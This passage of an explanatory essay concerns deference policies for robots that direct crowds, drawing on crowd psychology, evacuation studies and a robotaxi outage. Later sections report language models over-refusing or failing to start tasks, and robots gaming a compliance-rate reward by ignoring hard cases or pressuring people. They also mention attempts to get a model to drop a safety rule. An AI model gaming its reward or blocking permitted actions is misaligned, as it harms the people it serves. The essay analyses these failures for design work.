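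A robot can get some idea of who copied whom from timing and sight lines. People who refuse before they could have seen anyone else refuse, or who arrive from different streets, have probably decided separately. Different reasons from several people that point to the same problem are even better evidence.

People can also refuse together without copying one another, for example because they have all just heard a station announcement that contradicts the robot. Their refusals then rest on one source, though the announcement may be based on better information than the robot has.

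A correct direction can become wrong when most people refuse to follow it. For example, a driver who obeys a robot's signal to stop while every other car keeps moving may be hit from behind. If people should obey a robot because it coordinates them, that reason no longer applies when hardly anyone follows its direction. The robot should then withdraw the direction and call an officer.

### How policing can unite a crowd

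Refusal also spreads when people come to see themselves as a group that the authorities are treating unfairly. Early crowd psychologists such as Gustave Le Bon overlooked this. They thought people in crowds lost their reason and became dangerous, so the authorities had to control them. Stott (2026), in *Crowd psychology and the politics of co‐production*, traces how this idea passed into American riot-control manuals in the 1960s and still influences police training there.

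The psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury helped develop a rival account, the elaborated social identity model. In this model, a crowd usually contains people with different aims who don't think of themselves as one group. If a few throw bottles and the police charge everyone, peaceful people who have been treated as enemies may feel closer to the bottle-throwers than to the police, and those who want a fight gain influence. The police then take the new hostility as proof that the crowd was dangerous all along. If officers instead help people do what they came to do and act only against offenders, the others have little reason to side with the offenders and may even restrain them.

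Much of the field evidence comes from football. At the 2004 European Championship in Portugal, one police force worked with Stott's team, while another, the Guarda Nacional Republicana, kept its traditional methods. There were two riots in the Guarda's areas and none in the other force's, according to Times Higher Education's *Softly, softly is the way to defuse the madding crowd*. *Tackling football hooliganism* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2008) combined structured observation of the tournament with a survey of England fans. It attributed the general lack of disorder largely to non-paramilitary policing, which isolated violent fans from the rest. But the forces chose their own methods and policed different places, and two riots are too few to rule out other explanations.

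Cardiff City's supporters had a history of hooliganism, including two high-profile riots in 2001 and 2002. The club, its fans, the local authority and South Wales Police then adopted an approach based on dialogue and proportionate policing. *Study identifies best approach to policing football matches* (2011) reports that disorder fell steeply over the next few seasons and that arrests and policing costs halved. Arrests are a poor measure of disorder here, because officers who prefer dialogue will arrest fewer people for the same behaviour. The fall in serious incidents at the home ground is better evidence that the approach worked, but several things changed at once, so the approach may not explain the whole fall.

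Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. Becker, Hartwich and Radke (2024), in *The effect of apparent Police power at demonstrations against right‐wing populism*, put people into a virtual demonstration where police in either riot gear or ordinary uniforms stopped them. In both experiments, with 155 and 97 participants, people considered the police in riot gear less legitimate. In the second, riot gear also made them more inclined to resist the police directly. The experiment measured people's intentions, which may differ from what they would do on a real street.

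British policing began to change after Ian Tomlinson, a passer-by trying to leave the area, died during the 2009 G20 protests in London. The police inspectorate rejected classical crowd theory and recommended the social identity model instead. Sweden, the UK and South Korea now have specialist units that talk to protest organisers, according to *A critical review of the US Senate examination report*. Columbus, Ohio, also uses dialogue officers, and Portland has adopted the approach. Stott helped design several of these programmes and has worked inside the American ones, so independent evaluations would be more convincing. He acknowledges the criticism that preventing conflict with the state may hold back social change.

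None of these studies tested a robot, so applying them to robots is an inference. A robot probably shouldn't scold everyone on the pavement because two people crossed on red, since this could give the others a reason to side with those two. The Hangzhou robots address one rider through a directional speaker, which fits the research better. A robot could also help a crowd reach its destination, for instance by pointing out an open route when it closes another.

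Other parts of the research may not apply to robots. A robot with a fixed set of directions can't negotiate with organisers and change the plan, as a dialogue officer can. People may also laugh at a robot when they would have resented an officer, or they may resent the police who sent it. Researchers could test this by repeating Becker and colleagues' experiment with robots instead of officers.

### When standing still is dangerous

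Stopping is often the obvious way for a robot to yield, and it usually does no harm in an open square. In a very dense crowd, people can't stop or turn when they want to because those behind keep pressing forward. A robot that stops there becomes an obstacle that the people at the back can't see.

Even a small obstruction can cause a dangerous build-up. Suppose 180 people a minute enter a corridor that can carry 200 a minute, and a stationary robot blocks a third of the corridor's width. If capacity falls in proportion, only about 133 people a minute can get through. The queue grows by about 47 people a minute, and after five minutes more than 230 people are waiting in a space not designed for waiting.

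In a narrow passage, a robot can yield safely by moving with the flow towards a recess or a wider area, and it should do this before the crowd closes in. It shouldn't start pushing through people once they are packed together. Locking the wheels may protect a robot from a vandal, but staff need a quick way to unlock them and pull a 98-kilogram machine clear. Keeping the robot out of narrow passages and having it give directions from the side would be safer still.

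### A fleet that stopped together

A robotaxi outage in Wuhan shows what can happen when many machines respond to a problem by stopping. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across the city. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who put the number of cars at 100 or more. The police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos in which other vehicles had run into stationary robotaxis from behind.

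Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) describes a passenger called Luka whose robotaxi stopped on an expressway. He needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, who asked him to stay in the car. The traffic was too heavy for him to get out safely, so after an hour he phoned the police, and they had someone drive the car to safety. The instruction to stay inside was sensible, but it depended on someone coming to help.

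The cause remains uncertain, and Baidu had still not disclosed it in early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). In *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, 数智研究社 (2026) blames a lost connection to the company's servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule that stopped each car where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software, and that the cars should ideally have pulled over. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in a similar way in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out the traffic lights, according to China Daily.

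If 数智研究社 is right, the rule may have been reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it failed because a shared fault triggered it in about a hundred cars at once, some of them on fast roads, and overwhelmed the people who were supposed to help. A city would run the same risk if it programmed its traffic robots to freeze whenever they lost contact with headquarters or whenever a crowd refused their directions. Networks are most likely to be overloaded, and crowds most likely to be dense, during festivals and emergencies.

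A robot should also discount agreement among robots that share software. If 15 robots with the same map all direct people to the same exit, their agreement is no better evidence than one robot's direction, just as four people who copy a refusal add no evidence to the first. Three people who refuse for separate reasons could easily provide stronger evidence than all 15 robots.

After the stoppage, China suspended new licences for self-driving cars with no human ready to take over, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that authorisations were back in force by July. In August, Apollo Go resumed service in some of Wuhan's outer districts.

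The government also issued a mandatory safety standard on 30 July that specifies when and how an automated vehicle must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It will take effect in July 2027 (Legal Daily, *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布*, 2026). Under an earlier draft, if the user couldn't take over, the vehicle had to be able to change lanes and reach a place where it could stop without obstructing traffic (Sidley, *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, 2026). The version that officials completed in June also required the most highly automated vehicles to manage risks without relying on remote assistance (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

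The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles, not robots that direct traffic, but the same requirements would make sense for them. A robot should have a safe place to go when it yields and be able to get there without a network connection.

### Do emergencies justify more insistence?

A robot has good reason to be more insistent in a fire. People often collect their belongings before leaving and may underestimate how long it takes to get out. The robot has little time to explain itself, and following a correct direction could save someone's life.

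However, a wrong direction also does more harm in an emergency, and people may still follow it, as the volunteers did when they followed a robot through the smoke.

*Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of leading reluctant people out of a burning building. Twenty participants, recruited through a university, each played two rounds of a computer simulation set in a smoke-filled school. They had three minutes to escape but could earn a bonus by collecting items on the way. The bonus was $0.05 times the square of the number of items, so ten items were worth $5. Anyone who failed to escape in time lost the whole bonus.

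In one round, a "nudging" robot tried to draw the participant along, without touching them, by heading for the exit from the start. It came back if it lost sight of them. In the other round, a "waiting" robot stayed close and set off only when the participant pressed a button. Both robots displayed a map and arrows to the exit.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped in time | 2 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
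| Ratings of the two robots | Nudging robot better | Waiting robot equal or slightly better |

Hu and colleagues found no strong difference between the robots in escape rates or times. In the first round, people with the nudging robot ended up closer to the exit on average and found it more helpful, clearer and more trustworthy. But with only two escapes and about ten people per robot, that round was unlikely to show a difference in escape rates. Practice made far more difference than either robot, which suggests that fire drills may help more than a more insistent robot.

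The waiting robot also caused problems. Eleven of the 20 participants said it blocked their way or trapped them as they left rooms. A robot that defers to people by staying close can therefore obstruct them more than one that goes ahead.

Although Hu and colleagues designed the game to tempt people with items, only three participants said they ignored the robot to collect them. Thirteen stopped following it once they saw the exit for themselves, eight doubted its guidance and six found its movements confusing. Someone who can see the exit no longer needs a guide, so the robot should let them go and help others.

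Fourteen participants became more compliant when they thought the danger had grown, for example when the alarm sounded. Accurate information about the danger may therefore produce much of the compliance that designers hope to get from pressure. Some participants thought the smoke was getting thicker when it never changed, and a robot that exaggerated the danger could exploit the same mistake, so the information must be accurate.

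#### Robots against an attacker

In a school shooting, the person resisting the robot is the source of the danger. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* describes an experiment in which 150 men, mostly university students, played the attacker for five minutes in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. In four of the five conditions, each with 30 participants, two robots, one on each floor, tried to distract the attacker. The robots either followed five metres behind him or raced to where software predicted he would be in five seconds.

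| Condition | Average number of simulated victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Robot moves in front, no other distraction | 32.1 |
| Robot moves in front, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Robot follows, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Robot moves in front, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The last condition had 46.6% fewer victims than the one without a robot, and this difference remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The evidence that robots helped in general was weaker, because the average reduction of 25.5% across all four robot conditions was not quite significant after the correction (p = 0.057).

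Smoke seems to have mattered more than confrontation. Adding smoke to a robot that already had lights and a siren cut the number of victims by 35.6%. When the robot used smoke, whether it moved in front of the attacker or followed made no significant difference (p = 0.094 before correction).

The simulated robots had perfect sensors and got the attacker's location from cameras. The experiment didn't measure whether smoke would slow people trying to escape, or whether a robot would get in rescuers' way. A false alarm could fill a school corridor with smoke.

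These results apply to defending people from an attacker, not to persuading someone to leave a building. The robots gave no directions for anyone to refuse. Even if a robot may obstruct a gunman, it doesn't follow that it may obstruct a frightened parent who refuses to leave.

### Someone who turns back for a child

Suppose a robot is leading people out of a burning building when a man heads back inside. The robot has good reason to urge him to leave if he only wants his laptop, but he has a very good reason to refuse if his daughter is still in there. A camera would show the same movement in both cases, and Hu and colleagues warn that robots may be unable to sense "the presence of victims".

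The robot should first ask, "Is someone still inside?" Misjudging the answer could be fatal, because the robot might let a man risk his life for his laptop or stop a father from rescuing his child.

Even if he is telling the truth, going back may be a mistake. Suppose he has a 40% chance of saving a child who would otherwise die and a 10% chance of dying himself. Going back then saves 0.3 lives on average. If thick smoke has cut his chance of saving her to 5% and raised his own risk to 50%, going back loses 0.45 lives on average. If the robot's sensors show that the stairs are impassable, it should tell him. It should also ask if he knows which room she is in, pass that on to firefighters, and tell him at once if someone has already brought her out.

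The robot can speak loudly, repeat the warning and point to a safer route. But it shouldn't block the doorway, because a struggle there would waste time and hold up everyone behind the father. He knows about the fire and has decided to take the risk, unlike a child who runs towards a bus without noticing the danger.

A firefighter might still hold him back, and might be right to. The firefighter can judge the state of the building, listen to him and send someone else in to look for the girl. A robot usually can't do all of these things, so it shouldn't have the same permission.

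The case is hardest when his refusal endangers other people, for instance because opening a fire door would let smoke into a stairwell full of evacuees. His willingness to risk his own life doesn't entitle him to risk theirs. When the robot or the building can keep the door closed, a fire officer should decide whether to do so if there is time to reach one. Otherwise, keeping it closed is defensible only if the danger to the people on the stairs is clear and the robot can direct him to another way in.

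When a man goes back inside for his child, other people may turn back too. Most of them will have no child inside, so the robot should keep directing them to the exit while letting him pass.

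## Writing a deference policy

"Yield when people refuse" is a reasonable principle, but it is too vague for a robot to follow. It doesn't specify what counts as a refusal, how soon the robot should yield or what it should do when it yields. An inspector couldn't tell whether a robot had followed it either, because almost any record of the robot's behaviour would fit. Designers have to replace it with conditions the robot can detect and actions it can perform.

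### From a principle to a rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write a deference rule for a home-care robot. Designers first list what the robot can sense and do. They then work with lawyers, ethicists and users to choose a measurable stand-in for each principle. The stand-in for respect for autonomy is whether the person assents to the robot calling for help. Under the resulting rule, a robot that finds someone on the floor must call emergency support within four minutes if the person assents. If the person does not assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

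Another rule requires the robot to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If someone on the floor refuses help and the alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call by the third minute after the refusal but may not call until the fourth. Software that compares rules can find such conflicts before anyone deploys the robot. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. Letting the alarm override the refusal might be better, because a fire can also endanger neighbours who haven't refused help. The software can also detect rules that fail to prevent a known harm or are too strict for the robot to do its job.

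*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar form for a robot that leads exercises in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient does too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are and what they would like, such as a longer rest. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several conditions hold at once, the last one in the list takes priority. A separate program, the enforcer, monitors the robot and corrects its behaviour to keep it within the rules. In simulations and tests on a real robot, the enforcer caused almost no delay.

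### A robot at a closed stairway

The station policy that follows is an illustration. Its inputs, states, limits and numbers are invented, and no station is known to use it.

Staff at an underground station have closed a stairway to people going down because the platform is crowded. A robot at the top blocks the down side with one arm, leaves the up side open, and directs passengers to another entrance four minutes' walk away. A woman walks up to the robot's arm. Her six-year-old son went down just before the stairway closed and is alone on the platform.

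The policy uses five inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from | Value for the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Likely kind of refusal | Her words, gaze and movements | A more urgent duty |
| Confidence in the detection | Cameras, and a check that the closure is still in force | High, because she is clearly heading down |
| Severity of the hazard | Staff set it when they close the stairs | Moderate, and rising as more people arrive |
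| Who bears the risk | Staff set it when they close the stairs | Mostly the people already on the platform |
| Whether the robot can reach a human | A test message to the control room every minute | Yes |

Staff set the severity and who bears the risk because the robot can't see the platform. The robot estimates the other inputs and will often be unsure of them. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) extends rules of this kind with fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. This suits crowding, which varies by degree, but not the mother's claim about her son. He is either on the platform or not, so the robot's uncertainty about him is a matter of probability.

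The robot is always in one of four states: asking, explaining, handing over or standing aside. Standing aside means lowering its arm and letting the person pass.

| State | What happens | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The person doesn't seem to notice | Asks once more, adding a light and a gesture, then hands over |
| Ask | The person notices but stays, or objects | Explains the closure and asks what the problem is |
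| Ask or explain | The person can't manage the other route | Hands over, so that staff can help |
| Explain | The person still refuses, and the hazard is minor or mostly theirs | Stands aside |
| Explain | The person still refuses, and others face a serious risk | Hands over |
| Hand over | A member of staff decides | Follows the decision, within the three limits below |
| Hand over | Nobody answers within 20 seconds | Stands aside, warns the person and keeps calling |
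| Any | The robot finds that it misjudged the person, or the closure ends | Apologises and stands aside |
| Any | The person claims an emergency | Stands aside and notifies the control room |
| Any | The person complies or leaves | Turns to the next passenger |

The robot stands aside when nobody answers because it shouldn't keep a person in an argument that no one is available to settle. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a similar fallback for robots in places such as hospitals and care homes. When the robot has a problem, it secures anything it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. Withdrawing first makes it less likely to be in anyone's way while it waits for help.

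Eide and Holt also argue that being able to do a task doesn't give a robot permission to do it. Under their scheme, each authorisation covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. Permission to close this stairway would not let the robot close a fire exit, or a stairway at another station. The scheme is a proposal from a company, Wybe Labs, and Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated its numerical thresholds.

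### Three limits in temporal logic

A table of transitions is easy to get wrong, so designers also need a few limits that hold whatever state the robot is in. They can write these in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. For each person p:

1. Never make more than three requests: **G (requestsₚ ≤ 3)**
2. Never obstruct an exit: **G ¬obstructs_exit**
3. Always give way and notify a human when someone claims an emergency: **G (claimₚ → (F≤2 (asideₚ W goneₚ) ∧ F≤5 notifyₚ))**

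G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". F≤2 means "at some moment within the next two seconds". "a W b" means that a stays true until b happens, or forever if b never happens. The third formula requires the robot to stand aside within two seconds of a claim and stay aside until the person leaves, and to notify a human within five seconds.

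If the third formula used a plain F, which means "eventually", a robot that lowered its arm an hour later would satisfy the rule. Without the W, the robot could lower its arm for an instant, raise it again in front of her, and still comply.

An inspector can check all three limits against the robot's log only if the terms in the formulas match what happens at the stairs. The robot's explanation has to count as a request because it repeats the direction. If the cameras lose track of the mother and the robot treats her as a new person, it could ask her six times while its log shows three. The robot can also satisfy "notify" by sending an alert that doesn't reach anyone who can help, as in Huntington Park. An inspector should test this by claiming an emergency at the stairs and seeing whether anyone comes.

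The limits can also conflict. If the robot had to roll aside to let the mother down, and the only free space was in the path of people coming up, it could not give way without obstructing an exit. The operator can prevent this by choosing a post where the robot only has to lower an arm. The order of the rules matters too. If designers wrote the policy as a list in which the last true condition takes priority, as De Sanctis and colleagues do, the emergency rule would have to come last. If the rule about handing over came after it, a mother who had already refused once would have to wait for the control room, even in an emergency.

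The third limit would be dangerous if the stairs had collapsed and only the robot's arm kept passengers from the drop. In that case, the operator should lock a gate and leave any decision to open it to staff, so that the robot can give way without letting anyone fall.

### The mother and the impostor

The robot asks the mother to use the other entrance. She answers that her son is down there. The robot doesn't repeat its request or try to judge whether she is telling the truth, and it lowers its arm within two seconds. It tells the control room that a child may be alone on the platform. As she passes, it asks her what he is wearing, but doesn't make her stop to answer. Staff on the platform start looking for him. When she has gone, the robot raises its arm and goes back to directing other passengers.

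A man behind her overhears this and doesn't want to walk for four minutes, so he tells the robot that his daughter is on the platform. The robot lets him pass too. The platform is now slightly more crowded, and two members of staff may spend ten minutes looking for a girl who doesn't exist.

The rule lets some impostors through because wrongly stopping a parent is much worse. If stopping one real parent does as much harm as letting 50 impostors through, the robot should give way whenever more than one claim in 51 (about 2%) is true. Demanding proof would probably work badly anyway, since a practised liar may answer better than a panicking parent.

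*HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated test of household robots, shows why designers should weigh these errors separately. The AI models it tested generally intervened when they shouldn't have more often than they failed to intervene when they should have, although one model often failed to act. The test counts a needless intervention and a missed emergency as equal failures, even though their consequences differ. A station that scored its robot this way would rate letting the impostor through and stopping the mother as equally bad.

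The trick does more harm if it becomes well known. Suppose the robot turns away 200 people an hour. One impostor an hour is a nuisance, but 40 would take up more than 13 hours of staff time every hour, and a fifth of the passengers would still reach the crowded platform. Staff would soon stop searching properly, which would put real lost children at risk.

The station could respond to false claims without making the robot stricter. Staff could meet each claimant at the bottom of the stairs and help look for the child. A parent would welcome the help, while an impostor would have to keep up the lie in front of a person. If the number of claims kept rising, a human should take over from the robot at the top of the stairs. Until then, the robot should continue to give way, because the next parent's child could be in just as much danger however many other claims are false.

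### When the machine is the one refusing

The robot could also ask claimants to accept responsibility for what happens if they go down. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the reverse case, in which a machine refuses a person's command. In one example, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross on green, but it refuses because a driver is running the red light. In another, a robot taxi won't make an illegal U-turn for a passenger who needs to get to hospital.

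They argue that the machine must give reasons for refusing and that the user should sometimes be able to overrule it. A user could overrule a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects other people, who can't consent to the risk. In an emergency, the user could also overrule a refusal meant to maintain efficiency or prevent damage to the machine. Nobody could overrule a refusal when the task is impossible. To overrule the machine, the user would have to show that they have the authority and accept liability.

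The distinction between risk to oneself and risk to others also applies to people who refuse a robot's directions, as does the point about impossible tasks. The exception for emergencies applies too, so the mother doesn't have to walk to the other entrance just to keep the crowd moving smoothly.

Slavkovik and colleagues also describe five tests, from earlier work by Briggs and Scheutz, that a robot can apply before accepting a command. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, is required to do it by its role and can do it without violating a norm. A robot that gives directions could apply the same tests to the person it is directing. The mother knows the other route and can walk it, but following the direction would violate a norm because she would have to leave a small child alone for longer. The robot therefore has good reason to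 withdraw the direction.

A machine has to explain itself when it refuses its user or gives directions to a passer-by, but a passer-by who refuses those directions doesn't have to explain why. The robot should ask for a reason because the answer is useful, and it shouldn't treat silence as an admission of guilt.

The requirement to accept liability is also a poor fit for a passer-by. The mother is a stranger in a hurry, and she can't accept a risk on behalf of the people on the platform. The requirement is much better suited to the control-room operator, who has the authority to reopen the stairs and should answer for the decision.

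Slavkovik and colleagues would even let users overrule a machine's refusal to do something illegal, if the users understand the violation and take on the liability. That is hard to accept when the machine itself would break the law. Yielding to a person who breaks a minor rule is easier to justify than obeying an order to break it, because a robot that yields only stops trying to prevent someone else's act.

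Finally, they sketch three ways to build a machine that can refuse. It can have a fixed list of commands to reject, run a series of checks when certain thresholds are crossed, or learn from experience when to consider refusing. A deference policy could use any of these. The station policy combines checks with one fixed rule for emergencies. Learning would be riskier because, if staff had doubted some groups of passengers more than others, the robot could learn to do the same.

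### Fixed rules or written principles

The third limit treats a claim of emergency as either present or absent, but the mother never used the word "emergency". Another parent might say the same thing in Portuguese, or just shout a child's name down the stairs. A list of trigger phrases would miss many such claims. A language model would probably recognise more of them, so designers might be tempted to give it the whole policy in plain words and let it decide what to do.

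Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They used robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that a model reads before judging an instruction. The researchers had a model generate dangerous versions of everyday scenes and write rules to prevent the harm. Another step was to search for situations where a rule would go wrong and amend the rule. One resulting rule tells the robot to seek help from human supervisors in unfamiliar situations.

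Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark they built for semantic safety, which means avoiding common-sense hazards such as a soft toy on a hot stove. The constitution with the best overall score agreed with people's judgements 87.7% of the time in normal use, compared with 83.6% for the same model without one. It helped much more when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad, though they asked the model without a constitution a different question. They suggest that specific rules hold up better under that instruction because they leave less to interpretation. For example, a model can apply "Do not exit the fenced area" without any sense of right and wrong.

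That constitution was about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before using it, but few station managers could check one that long for a clause that would keep the mother from her son. A 32-rule version was less than a twentieth as long and scored only two percentage points lower overall, so it is a much better choice for a policy the public needs to understand.

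Models can also interpret plain-language rules in odd ways. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. A rule such as "protect vulnerable people from crowds" could lead a model to stop the mother for her own good. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution will be perfect, and that models need common sense to apply one.

Models also have to connect written rules to what the robot's cameras show. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of September 2025 identified more than 90% of risks in written scenarios but did worse with video. When they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture, every model broke the limits at least 30% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, but a station robot may have to run a smaller model on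 board, and smaller models generally scored lower.

Google DeepMind's latest benchmark in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to a deference policy. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that the benchmark lacks timed faults and disturbances that change as the robot works, both of which are common in a station. The published descriptions also don't mention a person refusing the robot's directions.

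Safe behaviour in one setting can also be unsafe in another. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only when the area was clear. A busy stairway would rarely be clear, so a robot with this rule might freeze with its arm across the stairs. Google DeepMind's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in transportation. For a post like this one, an operator would need either a different model or both a separate safety system and Google's agreement.

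Current models don't follow written policies reliably. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with a safety policy written in plain language. The model controlling the robot had to apply the policy, as did three automatic checkpoints that reviewed the task, each action and any step that might be irreversible. Harmful behaviour fell for every model tested this way, and GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in simulation. But Gemini 4 Argon sometimes appeared to ignore the policy. Some models also became too cautious around people when they controlled a real robot arm, and often didn't start the task. At the stairs, a model that did nothing would leave its arm in the mother's way.

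Fixed rules are easier to inspect but depend on someone translating a messy situation into their terms. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) combine fixed rules with a language model. The model translates plain-language safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings into temporal logic formulas. A second program then checks the robot's plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it violates any of them. The researchers prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, but acknowledge that safety still depends on the translation being right.

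In the station, a mistranslation could go unnoticed. If the model doesn't recognise "my son is down there" as a claim, the log won't contain one, and the robot will satisfy all three limits while it keeps the mother from her child. Ravichandran and colleagues also shield their translating model from anything users say, so that nobody can get it to drop a rule. But a robot with a deference policy has to listen to strangers, because what they say may be the reason to yield.

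A station could keep the three limits as fixed rules and use a language model only to listen and explain. The model would report whether someone may be claiming an emergency, but it couldn't change the limits or reject a claim as false. In uncertain cases, it would report a claim. Someone could then get down the stairs by lying about an emergency, but couldn't persuade the robot to block the stairs for anyone else.

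## Training and auditing the policy before deployment

Even if a station sets the robot's limits in advance, the robot still has a lot to learn, such as how to get a distracted person's attention and when to stop explaining. Designers often teach these skills by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. The program learns whatever raises the score, even if the designers didn't want it.

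### Rewarding the compliance rate

An obvious way to score a robot that directs people is by how often they comply. Suppose the robot addresses 100 people who are standing where they shouldn't, and 60 of them comply 90% of the time while the other 40 comply 20% of the time.

| What the robot does | People addressed | People who comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses everyone | 100 | 62 | 62% |
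| Addresses only the 60 who usually comply | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Addresses everyone, adding a light and a gesture that raise the other group's compliance to 50% | 100 | 74 | 74% |

A robot that maximised its compliance rate would ignore the 40 people, even though eight fewer people would move out of danger. It would also have no reason to try the light and the gesture, which help most but have a compliance rate of only 74%. The 40 might be deaf, wearing headphones or unable to speak the local language. The robot could learn to ignore them without anyone programming it to discriminate.

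The robot could also raise its score by waiting to speak until the light was about to change, or by addressing people who had already begun to move, as five visitors in the Kyoto queue had.

Pressuring people also raises the score, even when the robot is wrong. In the earlier made-up example, people follow 88% of all directions but only a quarter of the wrong ones. If the robot learned to frighten everyone into obeying, that 88% would rise to 100%. But the average value of a direction would fall from 0.73 to 0.4, because four times as many people would follow the wrong ones.

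Designers can count everyone who needed a direction, including those the robot ignored, so that it can't improve its score by ignoring people. To discourage it from pressuring people, they can reward it for each correct direction that someone follows and penalise it more heavily for each wrong one. In a simulator, the correct directions are known, but on a real street people would have to review a sample of the video to judge them.

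They might also penalize the robot for each request to stop it from nagging, but this can make it ignore the 40 people again. If a success is worth 1 and each request subtracts 0.25, addressing someone with a 20% chance of complying loses 0.05 on average. It would be better to penalize only repeated requests.

### Constraints during training

Some harms are easier to limit than to price. Constrained reinforcement learning lets designers set a budget for them. The robot looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward R among those that keep the expected number of breaches C within a budget d:

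maximise E[ΣR] while keeping E[ΣC] ≤ d

A common method turns this into a single score:

E[ΣR] − λ × (E[ΣC] − d)

Here λ is the penalty for each breach. The training program raises λ when the robot exceeds its budget for breaches during a round of training, and lowers it when the robot stays within the budget. Designers therefore decide how many breaches they can tolerate, and don't have to guess which penalty would keep the robot within that limit.

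The budget applies only on average, however, so the breaches can be concentrated among a few people. Suppose designers allow the robot to obstruct someone in one encounter in 1,000, and one passenger in 100 uses a wheelchair. The robot could obstruct one wheelchair user in ten and nobody else, and still meet its budget. Designers can set a separate budget for each group, but they need enough training examples from each.

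The method also counts only the breaches that the system detects. If the software doesn't recognise a mother's words as a claim of emergency, the robot receives no penalty for stopping her. A robot learns to avoid breaches partly by committing them, so this stage should take place in a simulator.

### Shields while the robot works

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions before the robot performs them. The simplest kind, an action mask, removes actions from the list the robot can choose from. At the closed stairway, a mask could remove "ask again" after the third request. It could also remove "raise the arm" while someone who had claimed an emergency was still at the top of the stairs. Unlike a budget, a mask applies to every encounter.

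Other shields calculate how likely an action is to lead to a breach, and block it if the risk is too high. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) points out that existing shields need exact probabilities for how the world will respond, which designers usually don't have. It offers a shield that works with ranges of probabilities estimated from data. Under mild assumptions, this shield keeps the robot safe with high confidence, during and after training, without ruling out any policy that is safe for every probability in those ranges.

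Shields can also fail because the robot misperceives what is in front of it. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises earlier work for guarantees that rest mainly on the control software and often put no limit on vision errors. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, estimate those errors from labelled examples. Their shield tracks every situation the robot could plausibly be in, given what it has seen, and allows only actions that are safe enough across all of them. It improved safety over the best existing methods in four case studies.

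Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. If a robot misses 10 of 500 recorded claims of emergency, the 95% interval for its error rate is roughly 1% to 4%. But if nobody in the recordings spoke Portuguese, the station can infer very little from that interval about how often the robot would miss a Portuguese-speaking parent's claim.

The guarantee also covers only a limited number of steps. Even if it promised a 99.9% chance of safety in each encounter, a robot that turned away 200 passengers an hour could fail about once every five hours. Finally, Scarbro and Mangal assume that designers know how the world responds and are unsure only about what the robot perceives, but at a crowded stairway designers would be unsure about both.

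A shield also needs a safe default action. If it blocks every action while the robot's arm is across the stairs, the arm will stay there. The default for this post should be to lower the arm.

### A benchmark for disobedient robots

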